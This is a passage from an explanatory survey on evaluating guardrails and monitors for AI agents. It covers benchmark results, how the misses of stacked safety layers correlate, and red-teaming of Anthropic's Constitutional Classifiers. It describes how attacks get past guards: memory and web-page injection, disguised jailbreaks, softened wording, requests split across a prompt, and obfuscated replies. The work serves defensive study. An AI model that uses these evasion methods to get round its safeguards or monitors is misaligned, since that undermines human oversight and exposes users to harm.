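It allows the action if P(act) − P(not act) ≥ ε, where ε is a threshold the user sets. Suppose the only rule that separates the two options is "pay only listed accounts", and the account is not listed. If the rule has a weight of 2, the difference is about −0.76, and a threshold of −0.1 would block the payment. If the weight is 0.1, the difference is about −0.05, and the same threshold would allow it. A low learned weight could override a rule that the company meant to be absolute, which seems unsuitable for bank transfers.

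The main test used about 3,100 recorded runs of a web agent on six kinds of site, including a shop and a code repository. Chen and colleagues produced the unsafe runs with two attacks, one that corrupted the agent's memory and one that altered web pages. They compared ShieldAgent with GPT-4o and GuardAgent, an earlier design in which one language-model agent checks another. All the guards received the same policy. The ranges in the table cover the results from both attacks.

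| Guard | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Violated rules identified | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole policy in one prompt | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% | 6–7 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 82% | 15–18% | 69–75% | 75–80 |
| GuardAgent | 81–85% | 11–14% | 56–70% | 59–62 |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% | 31–34 |

The paper's headline recall of 90.1% is the share of violated rules that ShieldAgent identified, not the share of unsafe runs it caught. If safe and unsafe runs were equally common, as the design suggests, it missed about 13% of the unsafe runs, calculated from its accuracy and false alarm figures.

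Chen and colleagues also had the guards check each step as an agent worked and give it feedback. Among tasks the agent completed on GitLab, the code repository, the share that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% without a guard to 50.7% with ShieldAgent. About half of the completed tasks still broke the policy, far more than one would expect from the accuracy on recorded runs.

### A verdict before the reply

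AgentDoG 1.5 reads the agent's whole run, including the user's messages, tool descriptions, tool calls and results. It writes a short analysis and then a verdict of safe or unsafe. In a second task, it names the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm.

Liu and colleagues trained versions with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on only about 1,000 examples. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for the examples, and the researchers then selected the most useful ones. They wrote pairs of responses to a set of test prompts, one that identified the risk and one that missed it. For each pair, they computed the gradient of the model's loss on each response, which shows how changing the model's parameters would affect that loss. The weighted average of the differences gives a direction, g. The score of a training example z is

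s(z) = ∇loss(z) · g.

A high score means training on example z should make the model more likely to prefer the response that identifies the risk. The researchers kept the highest-scoring examples.

On ATBench, the main version with 4 billion parameters missed 19.7% of unsafe runs, and its precision and recall imply that it falsely flagged about 35% of safe runs. A variant trained on both tasks missed 24.3% of unsafe runs and falsely flagged about 19% of safe ones. GPT-5.4 missed only 12.9% but falsely flagged about 40%. The small guards compare well with the much larger GPT-5.4, but a company would struggle to use any of these models to block runs automatically in ordinary work.

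The deployed version checks the run once, just before the agent's final reply reaches the user. Liu and colleagues chose this point because checking every tool call would slow long tasks, and many agent frameworks offer no common place to do it. They tested this version on the OpenClaw agent, using cases where blocking the reply could still prevent the harm. The table shows how many attacks ended in an unsafe reply.

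| Test | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful financial operations | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Leaks of prompts and internal information | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| Attacks on personal agents | 33 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

AgentDoG 1.5 had a clear advantage only on the leaks, where Llama Guard 3 stopped none. The two performed nearly the same on the other tests, which were small. The results do not show how many legitimate replies each guard would have blocked.

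Liu and colleagues give the delay as less than a second, measured to the first token. But the system cannot release the reply until it has the verdict, which comes after the analysis. Their token counts and speeds imply that the 4-billion-parameter version takes about 8 to 10 seconds to reach a complete verdict, against about a tenth of a second for Llama Guard 3. Waiting that long once per task may be acceptable.

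A check that runs before the invoice agent replies can stop it from telling the user something false or leaking a secret, but can't stop a payment the agent has already made. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend combining the check with selective checks on tool calls and human approval for risky actions.

### Who decides that a run was unsafe

All these error rates depend on the labels they are measured against. For each instruction, Chen and colleagues attacked their web agent to make it break at least one chosen rule. Human annotators then reviewed each run's verdict and list of violated rules.

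The pipeline behind ATBench first picks a source of risk, a type of failure, a type of harm, and whether the agent will avoid the danger. A language model then writes the whole run, including the tool results. Fixed code checks the format, and another model checks whether the behaviour in the text supports the intended label. Generating runs this way makes rare dangers easy to cover, but the runs may be tidier than those of a real agent. AgentDoG 1.5 was also trained on runs from an extended version of the pipeline, which probably gives it an advantage on ATBench over models trained on other data.

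ATBench labels each run, not each step, and counts a run as unsafe if at least one step is unsafe. Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster at step 6 and reports the payment at step 9. A guard that reads all nine steps and returns "unsafe" is scored as correct, although only a verdict at step 6 would have stopped the payment. The miss rate for whole runs therefore does not show how often a gate that must decide before each tool call would miss an unsafe action. Measuring that requires a label for each proposed action, based only on the information available to the guard at that moment.

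Some cases have no obvious label. Suppose the agent notices that an invoice has a new account number, emails the sender to confirm it, receives a yes and pays. One annotator might accept this as a check, while another might object that the agent asked the person who may be committing the fraud. Repeated disagreement over such cases would limit what any test could show. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a perfect guard would score 95%. Chen and colleagues describe their human review but do not report how often reviewers disagreed, and Liu and colleagues report no disagreement rate for ATBench. Without that rate, a difference of two or three points between guards is hard to interpret.

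The finer labels may be difficult to assign. In the diagnostic task, AgentDoG 1.5 correctly named the source of the risk in 75.2% of unsafe runs but the type of failure in only 27.5%, despite training on the same scheme. The model may be bad at this task, and some of the categories may also overlap.

### Reporting protection and its costs together

Tests of a guard should report its drawbacks alongside its miss rate. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that control a simulated household robot. It tests six guards in 12 configurations on 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe ones, using five jailbreak methods to disguise the unsafe instructions. The table gives some results with GPT-4o as the agent's planner. The bypass rate is the share of attacks in which the guard never intervened.

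| Guard | Bypass rate | Attacks ending in harm | False alarms | Safe tasks completed | Time relative to no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the plan | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | 0.96–1.15 |
| EMBGuard, reading the plan | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | 0.96–1.15 |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

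Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are fine-tuned classifiers, and the time range covers all their configurations. AgentSpec applies fixed rules. RoboSafe uses a language model to write safety conditions and checks them before each action. RoboSafe performed best of the six against attacks by a wide margin, but it also stopped 91% of the safe tasks.

The harm rate partly measures the agent's skill, because a clumsy robot can fail to cause harm. The simulator decided the outcome where a task had a defined end state, and GPT-4o judged the rest. The time ratio understates the delay from guards that block often, because a blocked task ends early. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the guard's own computing time on safe tasks. AgentSpec took almost no time, the classifiers took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, and RoboSafe took 22.8 seconds.

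Comparing the measures also reveals an apparent inconsistency in the results for RoboGuard, which makes the agent replan when it finds a violation. Attacks bypassed it 82% of the time, yet it cut harm from 47.7% to 23.9%. Wang and colleagues credit the replanning, but intervening in 18% of attacks cannot by itself prevent harm in 24% of all attacks. Some attacks may have been counted as bypasses after RoboGuard had changed the plan, or the agent may have behaved differently between runs.

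Giving the classifiers the robot's camera view made them miss more attacks. When Llama Guard 3 Vision read the plan, adding the images raised its bypass rate from 44.4% to 66.1% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 21.7% to 11.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household images dilute the warning signs in the text. The images may simply have made the guard more lenient. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring both error rates across the full range of decision thresholds.

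Wang and colleagues also rank the guards by the average of five scores. Llama Guard 3 Vision comes first when it reads only the text of the instruction. In that setup it raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks but let 40% of attacks through. The average counts protection twice, through the bypass and harm rates, and treats a slow guard as comparable to a dangerous one. The separate scores are more useful because a company can decide for itself how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one fraudulent payment.

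### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

The same guard can perform very differently from one test to another. AgentDoG 1.5 missed 6.3% of unsafe runs on R-Judge, an older benchmark, and 19.7% on ATBench. AgentSpec's household rules cut hazardous tasks to zero in its developers' test, but 80.5% of attacks bypassed AgentSpec in the October 2026 robot benchmark. That benchmark used disguised attacks and a different set-up, so the two results don't contradict each other.

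*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) makes a better comparison by running several guards under the same conditions. It uses six benchmarks, four of which involve several agents working together. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate only from 27.1% to 22.1%, a much smaller effect than Meta found on AgentDojo. AgentDoG 1.5 reduced it to 19.1%, but success on legitimate tasks fell by more than chance variation in the unguarded agent would explain.

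Even these averages depend heavily on the mix of tests. OverThink, a benchmark of attacks that make a model waste computation on irrelevant reasoning, supplies 2,324 of the 6,615 attacks. LlamaFirewall targets other threats and had no effect on these. Without OverThink, it reduced successful attacks from 23.0% to 14.9%, as calculated from the sample counts. Removing OverThink also reverses the order of the two AgentDoG versions. Over all six benchmarks, the original AgentDoG let through 13.0% of attacks, fewer than version 1.5. Without OverThink, the original let through 11.9% and version 1.5 let through 11.1%.

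Kachuee and colleagues' own guard, MAS-Guard, did best overall, letting through 4.8%. It also had the most preparation for these tests. The researchers improved its prompts with an automated process, and a coding agent wrote its policies after reading the documentation and development samples for each public benchmark. The test cases were separate from those samples, but the other guards had no policies written for each benchmark, so part of MAS-Guard's lead may come from this tailoring.

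The same term can also mean different things in different papers. The ATBench results include a guard called ShieldAgent, but the citation is to a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, and the guard is apparently not the model Chen and colleagues built. "Recall" may be measured on attacks in one paper and on violated rules in another, and "latency" may mean the time to a first token, to a verdict or to the end of a task.

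A static test, which uses a fixed set of cases, is still a good way to choose between guards for a particular job. It can reveal a weakness, such as Llama Guard 3's failure to stop any of the leaks, and it lets a developer compare thresholds on identical cases. It cannot show how well a guard would withstand someone trying to defeat it. One attack method in the robot benchmark revised its prompts over ten rounds, but it targeted the agent's planner and did not adapt to the guard. The invoice company could build its own static test by adding forged invoices to its replay of last year's payments.

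## Measurements of stacked layers: do they miss the same cases?

The invoice company could put a judge behind its rule layer, so that a fraudulent payment goes out only if both miss it. The usual argument for stacking layers is that their miss rates multiply. If each layer misses 10% of fraudulent payments, two layers together should miss 1%, and a third of the same quality should reduce that to 0.1%.

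This assumes that the layers fail independently, so that the judge is no more likely to miss a payment that the rules missed than any other payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layering but nobody quantifies the value of a layer. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it an open question whether the layers around an agent fail independently enough to provide real assurance. Several 2026 studies have begun to measure this.

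### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ check the same harmful cases. For each layer, write 1 for every case it misses and 0 for every case it catches. The correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros is called φ (phi). It equals the joint miss rate (the share of cases that both layers miss) minus p₁p₂, divided by the product of the columns' standard deviations. Rearranging this definition gives an exact identity:

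joint miss = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of cases and their misses are uncorrelated (φ = 0), both miss the same case 1% of the time. That joint miss rate rises to 1.9% when φ is 0.1 and to 5.5% when φ is 0.5. When φ is 1, the layers miss exactly the same cases, so the second layer catches nothing that the first misses.

φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. The layers cannot jointly miss more cases than the better layer misses alone, so if p₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible value is

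φ_max = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁))).

For two layers with miss rates of 1% and 20%, φ_max is only 0.20, which means that the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses. For two layers that each miss 10% of cases, a φ of 0.20 would indicate modest overlap. φ also has a lower limit, because the joint miss rate cannot be negative. For the two layers with 10% miss rates, this limit is −0.11, which means that they never miss the same case.

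The identity shows how far the product of the layers' miss rates is from their joint miss rate on a particular set of cases. It cannot be used to predict how a new stack will perform, because calculating φ requires the joint miss rate, and φ may differ on another set of cases.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers faced the same problem with physical equipment. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two identical pumps, which fails only if neither pump starts. If one pump fails, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Engineers call failures that share a cause common-cause failures. They often summarise the risk as a β-factor, the probability that when one component fails, the others also fail from a common cause.

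Littlewood cites estimates of β between 0.07 and 0.4 and considers a system that works only if at least two of its three components work. To keep the system's failure probability below 0.1%, each component could fail up to 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only about 0.5% of the time with realistic common causes.

Software developers hoped to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write the same program. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) recount in *Modelling software design diversity*. Three-program systems that took a majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some of them were worse than some single programs.

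Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation a year earlier. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, which measures how difficult x is. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose two judges each miss 1% of clumsy forged invoices and 19% of skilful ones, and half the forgeries are skilful. Each judge misses 10% overall. Even if they have no common flaw and err independently on each invoice, they jointly miss 1.81% of forgeries, rather than the 1% that multiplying their overall miss rates would give, because both do badly on the skilful ones.

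Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

joint failure = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair misses a smaller share of inputs than the product of their separate miss rates. A rule layer and a judge might come close to this, because checking an account against the supplier list is no harder when the forgery is well written, and a judge might notice something odd in an invoice from a listed supplier.

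Littlewood and colleagues point out that using a different method for the second program can backfire. Even a very different method may be so much less reliable that two programs built by the first method would fail together less often than one built by each. They conclude that designers have to measure the dependence between versions and cannot just assume that versions fail independently.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

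Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this dependence for guardrails on tool calls. Of the 1,119 labelled actions in the test, 560 should have been blocked, 379 should have been allowed, and 180 called for a warning. Yang left the warning cases out of the error counts. The layers were AgentTrust's rules and four judges (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and a model from OpenAI). Every layer assessed every action, and no attacker adapted the actions to the layers.

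The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both. The measured rate was 1.3%, or 7 of 560 actions. Haiku also missed 10.5%, but 5.2% of the actions, or 29, got past both Haiku and Opus, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between misses (φ), calculated from these counts, is about −0.02 for the rules and Opus and 0.43 for the two judges. When Opus missed an action, the rules also missed it 12% of the time, close to their usual rate, while Haiku missed it 49% of the time.

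Yang expresses the value of a stack as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n_mult = ln(joint miss) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

n_mult is the log of the joint miss rate divided by the log of the geometric mean of the two layers' miss rates, √(p₁p₂). If the layers are independent, the joint miss rate is the square of this mean, so n_mult is 2. For the rules and Opus, n_mult is ln(0.0125)/ln(0.119), or about 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, it is ln(0.0518)/ln(0.105), or about 1.32, so the second judge counted as about a third of an independent layer.

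When miss rates differ, n_mult exceeds 1 even if the layers overlap as much as possible. The OpenAI judge missed only 8 actions when requests for human review counted as catches. Its n_mult with Haiku was 1.40, seemingly better than the 1.32 for Haiku and Opus, even though Haiku missed 6 of the same 8 actions. Complete overlap would have given 1.31. Yang therefore reports the complete-overlap value beside every n_mult.

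Combining different mechanisms also had an advantage in larger stacks. Yang took each possible panel of three judges and added either the remaining judge or the rules. Over the four panels, the added judge caught 21 actions that the panel had missed, and the rules caught 31. When requests for review counted as misses, the totals were 22 for the judge and 86 for the rules.

Choosing judges from different companies helped much less. Yang added a DeepSeek model, and its pairs with the other judges had n_mult values of 1.26 to 1.43, close to those for pairs of Claude models.

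### Better layers that do not improve the stack

Yang also added a pack of cloud-security rules to the rule layer. The pack cut the layer's own miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that the judges had missed. Testing the rule layer alone would therefore have shown an improvement, even though a company already using one of the judges would have gained no protection.

The pack even lowered n_mult for the rules with Opus, from 1.75 to 1.61, on the set of actions where it had most of its effect. The rules missed fewer cases, but the number missed by both layers stayed the same, so joint misses made up a larger share of the rules' remaining misses. A low n_mult therefore doesn't always mean a worse stack. A high n_mult doesn't guarantee a safe stack either, because the layers may each miss a lot. AgentTrust's rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in that same set, and an independent layer that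 misses half of all attacks can only halve the number that get past the other layer.

### What to do with "review"

A guardrail can ask for human review instead of allowing or blocking an action. If the person always stops harmful actions, each such request is a catch. If nobody responds and the action eventually goes ahead, it is a miss. Yang's stack had no human reviewer, so Yang calculated the results both ways:

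| Stack | Joint misses if review is a catch | n_mult | Joint misses if review is a miss | n_mult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| OpenAI judge and Haiku | 6 | 1.40 | 31 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and OpenAI judge | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |

Whether a review request counts as a catch or a miss matters most for the OpenAI judge, which requested review for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. If these requests count as catches, it was the most accurate judge, with a miss rate of 1.4% on its own. That rate rises to 9.8% if they count as misses, which is ordinary among the judges.

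Yang counts five conclusions that reversed in this way. Apart from the judge's miss rate, the change affected:

- its correlation with the other judges, which rose from 0.15–0.25 to at least 0.33;
- the number of actions it added to the three Claude judges, which fell from 21 to 13;
- the apparent benefit of mixing companies, which halved;
- comparisons between rule-and-judge pairs and pairs of judges on the largest set of actions, where the number that significantly favoured the rules rose from 6 of 12 to all 12.

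"Reversed" slightly overstates some of these, since a halved benefit is still a benefit. But the counting method clearly affects which judge a designer would choose. For the invoice company, a request for review is useful if the payment is held until a manager has examined it, though the manager may still approve a fraud. Both figures are worth reporting until someone has measured how accurately the managers judge these payments.

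### How firm the result is

Before collecting the final results for the Claude judges, Yang set a standard for independence based on the odds ratio. This is the odds that one layer misses a case when the other has missed it, divided by the odds when the other has caught it, and it equals 1 for independent layers. The whole 90% confidence interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four rule-and-judge pairs met this standard, and Yang does not claim that the rules and judges are independent. For the rules and Opus, the interval ran from 0.37 to 1.79, so the data are compatible with either a moderate tendency to miss the same cases or a tendency to miss different ones.

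All three original sets of actions came from Yang's own project. Yang then tested 558 risky shell commands from another team's benchmark, RedCode, and the layers did much worse. The rules missed 431 commands, and the Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. The misses of the rule-and-judge pairs were now about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Most of the overlap seemed to come from some commands being harder to catch than others, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

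Individual miss rates also changed considerably between collections. In the main test, Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 harmless ones. In a repeat, the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms. The service also answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with an older model, which Yang discovered only because the software had logged which model answered each call. The difference between rule-and-judge pairs and pairs of judges appeared again in the repeat, so it is more convincing than any single miss rate.

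### What judges have in common

Judges might miss the same cases because some cases are hard for everyone, or because the judges share a particular weakness. Yang tried to separate these explanations by using other layers' errors to measure each action's difficulty. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers were used to measure it and how review was counted. Yang concludes that the data do not determine the share. Two judges missed disguised actions together no more often than plain ones of similar difficulty, and apparently less often, so the results did not support the idea that disguised commands caused the overlap.

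Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a larger panel on a task unrelated to safety. Nine models from seven developers decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between their errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent votes, using a formula from survey sampling:

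n_eff = k / (1 + (k−1)φ̄) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is their average correlation. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ̄, or about 2.6, so adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. n_eff is not directly comparable to n_mult, because n_eff describes the information in a combined vote, while n_mult describes how often every layer misses.

All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. This result is more relevant to a guardrail stack than the panel's majority-vote accuracy, which applies only loosely because one layer can block an action on its own. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between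 predicted and actual accuracy, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may not capture what is hard for language models.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that the guards and the target model both did worse on harmful requests that were worded indirectly. The study used 647 harmful chat requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. The target model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. The guards also flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. For example, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 15% of the indirect ones.

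To test whether explicit wording drove a guard's verdicts, Karne measured the average difference between the guard's internal activations for the blunt and indirect versions of requests. Adding this difference to the activations for indirect requests, without changing the text, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. The guard was evidently treating bluntness as a sign of harm. Karne also tested seven monitors, including three that read the target model's activations. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent, although no attacker had tried to defeat them.

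### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied layers that face an attacker. Their automated search adjusted jailbreak prompts to get past a safeguard and obtain a harmful answer to one of 100 requests. The stack had seven parts: two statistical text filters, two probes, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that compares answers to slightly altered copies of a prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that researchers might call overlap:

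- Behaviour-level overlap is whether the same harmful requests succeed when each safeguard faces its own attack.
- Prompt-level overlap is whether two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompt. The joint-miss identity applies to this quantity.
- End-to-end failure is how often an attack on the assembled stack succeeds.

At the behaviour level, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65 for the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model. Overlap was similarly high with no safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times against the unprotected model, φ between two runs averaged 0.620, which means the attack tended to succeed on the same requests each time. The highest φ for a pair of safeguards was only 0.026 above this baseline, much less than the variation between runs.

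The baseline shows that φ can be high here without any similarity between the safeguards, but it does not show that they are independent. Most of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard, the average φ fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Using a statistical model of difficulty, they estimated that difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. On a second target model, controlling for difficulty removed only 34% of it.

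One text filter and one probe blocked none of the 800 attack prompts, so both passed on the target model's answers. At the prompt level, they therefore had a φ of 1.000 with each other and with the unprotected model. Without the comparison to the unprotected model, a designer might have concluded that the two safeguards had identical weaknesses and tried to make them more different, when the problem was that neither worked against this attack.

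A layer can also block many prompts and add little protection. On the second target, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, and its results still had a φ of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. Karne found a similar pattern without an attacker, where monitors were up to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered.

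The same probe also shows why a good average score can be misleading. On ordinary prompts, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It blocked 89 of 100 unmodified harmful prompts. On the main target model, it blocked none of the 300 prompts produced by the attack because they all scored below its threshold.

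The guard model was much stronger, reducing the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. But a second attack, which used another language model to rewrite the requests, got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts. For the other six safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the assembled stack with an estimate from separate attacks on each part. In the separate attacks, 47% of requests defeated every part, but 57% defeated the assembled stack. The best single part let through 65%, so the stack helped, but less than the separate tests suggested. Other red-team studies have attacked whole pipelines.

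Both target models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, date from 2023 and are much weaker than current models. They answered single chat prompts and could not call tools. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about modern agents, but tests on any model need an unprotected comparison.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Yang found little or no overlap between rules and judges, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed found high correlations between safeguards with very different designs. Much of the difference probably comes from what they counted as a failure. Yang counted a miss whenever a layer allowed a harmful action. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a failure only if the safeguard let the prompt through and the target model then gave a harmful answer, so when the target model refuses a request, every safeguard appears to succeed, even if none blocked it.

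Joint miss rates also depend on how the cases are chosen. Yang's actions were fixed in advance, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack searched for prompts that each safeguard would allow. The 1.3% joint miss rate for the rules and Opus is an average over Yang's actions. An attacker who found one of the seven actions that both missed could use it repeatedly and succeed far more often than 1.3% of the time.

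The two studies also tested different layers. All of Yang's least correlated pairs included hand-written rules about actions, which Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test. Their closest equivalents were statistical text filters, which blocked almost nothing under the main attack, so those results cannot show whether different mechanisms catch different cases.

The results are therefore compatible, but neither study shows why layers fail together. Yang compares only pattern-matching rules with general chat models, so it is unclear whether a permission system or a specially trained classifier would share fewer misses with a judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed cannot separate the effect of the shared target model from the effects of the test requests or the automated grader. They suggest keeping the safeguards fixed and changing the target model. If the shared model is responsible, making its safety training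 more robust should make the layers' failures less correlated.

### False alarms in a stack

A stack stops a harmless action if any of its layers does, so extra layers tend to raise the false alarm rate. For two layers with false alarm rates a₁ and a₂, the combined rate is a₁ + a₂ minus the rate at which both raise a false alarm. The more their false alarms overlap, the lower the combined rate. Two layers that each have a 5% false alarm rate would together stop 9.75% of harmless actions if their false alarms were independent, but only 5% if they always stopped the same ones.

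Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts. When the safeguards were used one at a time, 60 prompts were refused at least once. That is fewer than the 81 expected if the safeguards' refusals were independent, because they often refused the same prompts. However, the combined stack refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

The extra refusals came from interactions between the layers. The instruction that encourages refusal changed the target model's input, and the method that compares altered prompts changed it again. These changes affected the activations that the probes measured. Layers that all examine the same tool call and can only allow or block it should not interact in this way, though blocking one call may still change what the agent does next.

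Because layers add false alarms, a fair comparison holds a stack and a single guard to the same false alarm rate. Karne made this comparison on 344 requests that the target model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were softened. The best single guard let through 153 of them at a 1% false alarm rate. The best pair let through 108, but its combined false alarm rate was 1.8%. Loosening the single guard's threshold to reach the same 1.8% cut its misses to 116, so most of the pair's improvement came from accepting more false alarms. When Karne limited each pair's overall rate to 1%, no pair beat the best single guard by flagging every request that either monitor flagged, and a stack of all seven monitors let through 184.

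### How many cases a test needs

Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates is tempting partly because measuring a very low joint miss rate directly takes many cases. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a system must handle about 4,600 cases without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails at most once in a thousand. Yang's rules and four judges jointly missed 2 of 560 harmful actions, too few misses to estimate the rate precisely.

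The test also has to run every layer on every case. In a live stack, a judge placed after the rules never receives the payments the rules block, so its own miss rate and its φ with the rules remain unknown. The company can still count the frauds that get past both layers if it later discovers them.

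## Red-teaming, and the redesigns that followed it

If the invoice company rejects a forger's first invoice, the forger can change it and try again. Developers use red-teaming to test how well a guardrail holds up against repeated attempts like these. They pay people, or run programs, to look for failures before anyone else finds them. The test is adaptive because the attackers see how the guardrail responds and adjust their next attempt.

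Adaptive tests, in which attacks are tailored to the defence, can produce much higher attack success rates than static ones. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, built a pipeline that cut the success rate of ordinary attacks to 0% on one set of dangerous requests, but an attack designed for that pipeline succeeded 71% of the time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero.

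After such a result, a developer has to decide what to change. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of these decisions for its Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers guard conversations rather than payments, but each redesign responds to a weakness in the previous version. Anthropic also published how often attackers succeeded against each version, so readers can check whether the redesigns helped.

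### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained two classifiers to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the reply as the model produced it. The training data came from a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content to allow or block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude wrote prompts and replies of each kind, and the researchers added translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. To cover a new threat, they could edit the constitution and generate new data.

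The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most of the forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found one strategy that produced detailed answers to all ten test questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so the team built a lighter version. In a static test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

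Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough.

### Reading the reply together with the prompt

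*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing uncovered two classes of attack that could get past the pair of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker spreads a harmful request over parts of a prompt that each look harmless. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so that only someone with the prompt can understand it. The old design was vulnerable because neither classifier compared the prompt with the reply.

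These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues found this only slightly reassuring, because the loss varied so much between attacks that someone could probably find an attack with a smaller one.

They responded with the exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier checks the reply in small batches, each time with the prompt and the earlier part of the reply as context. The invoice company would need the same context to check its agent's emails, because "Yes, go ahead" could approve either a fraud or a lunch order.

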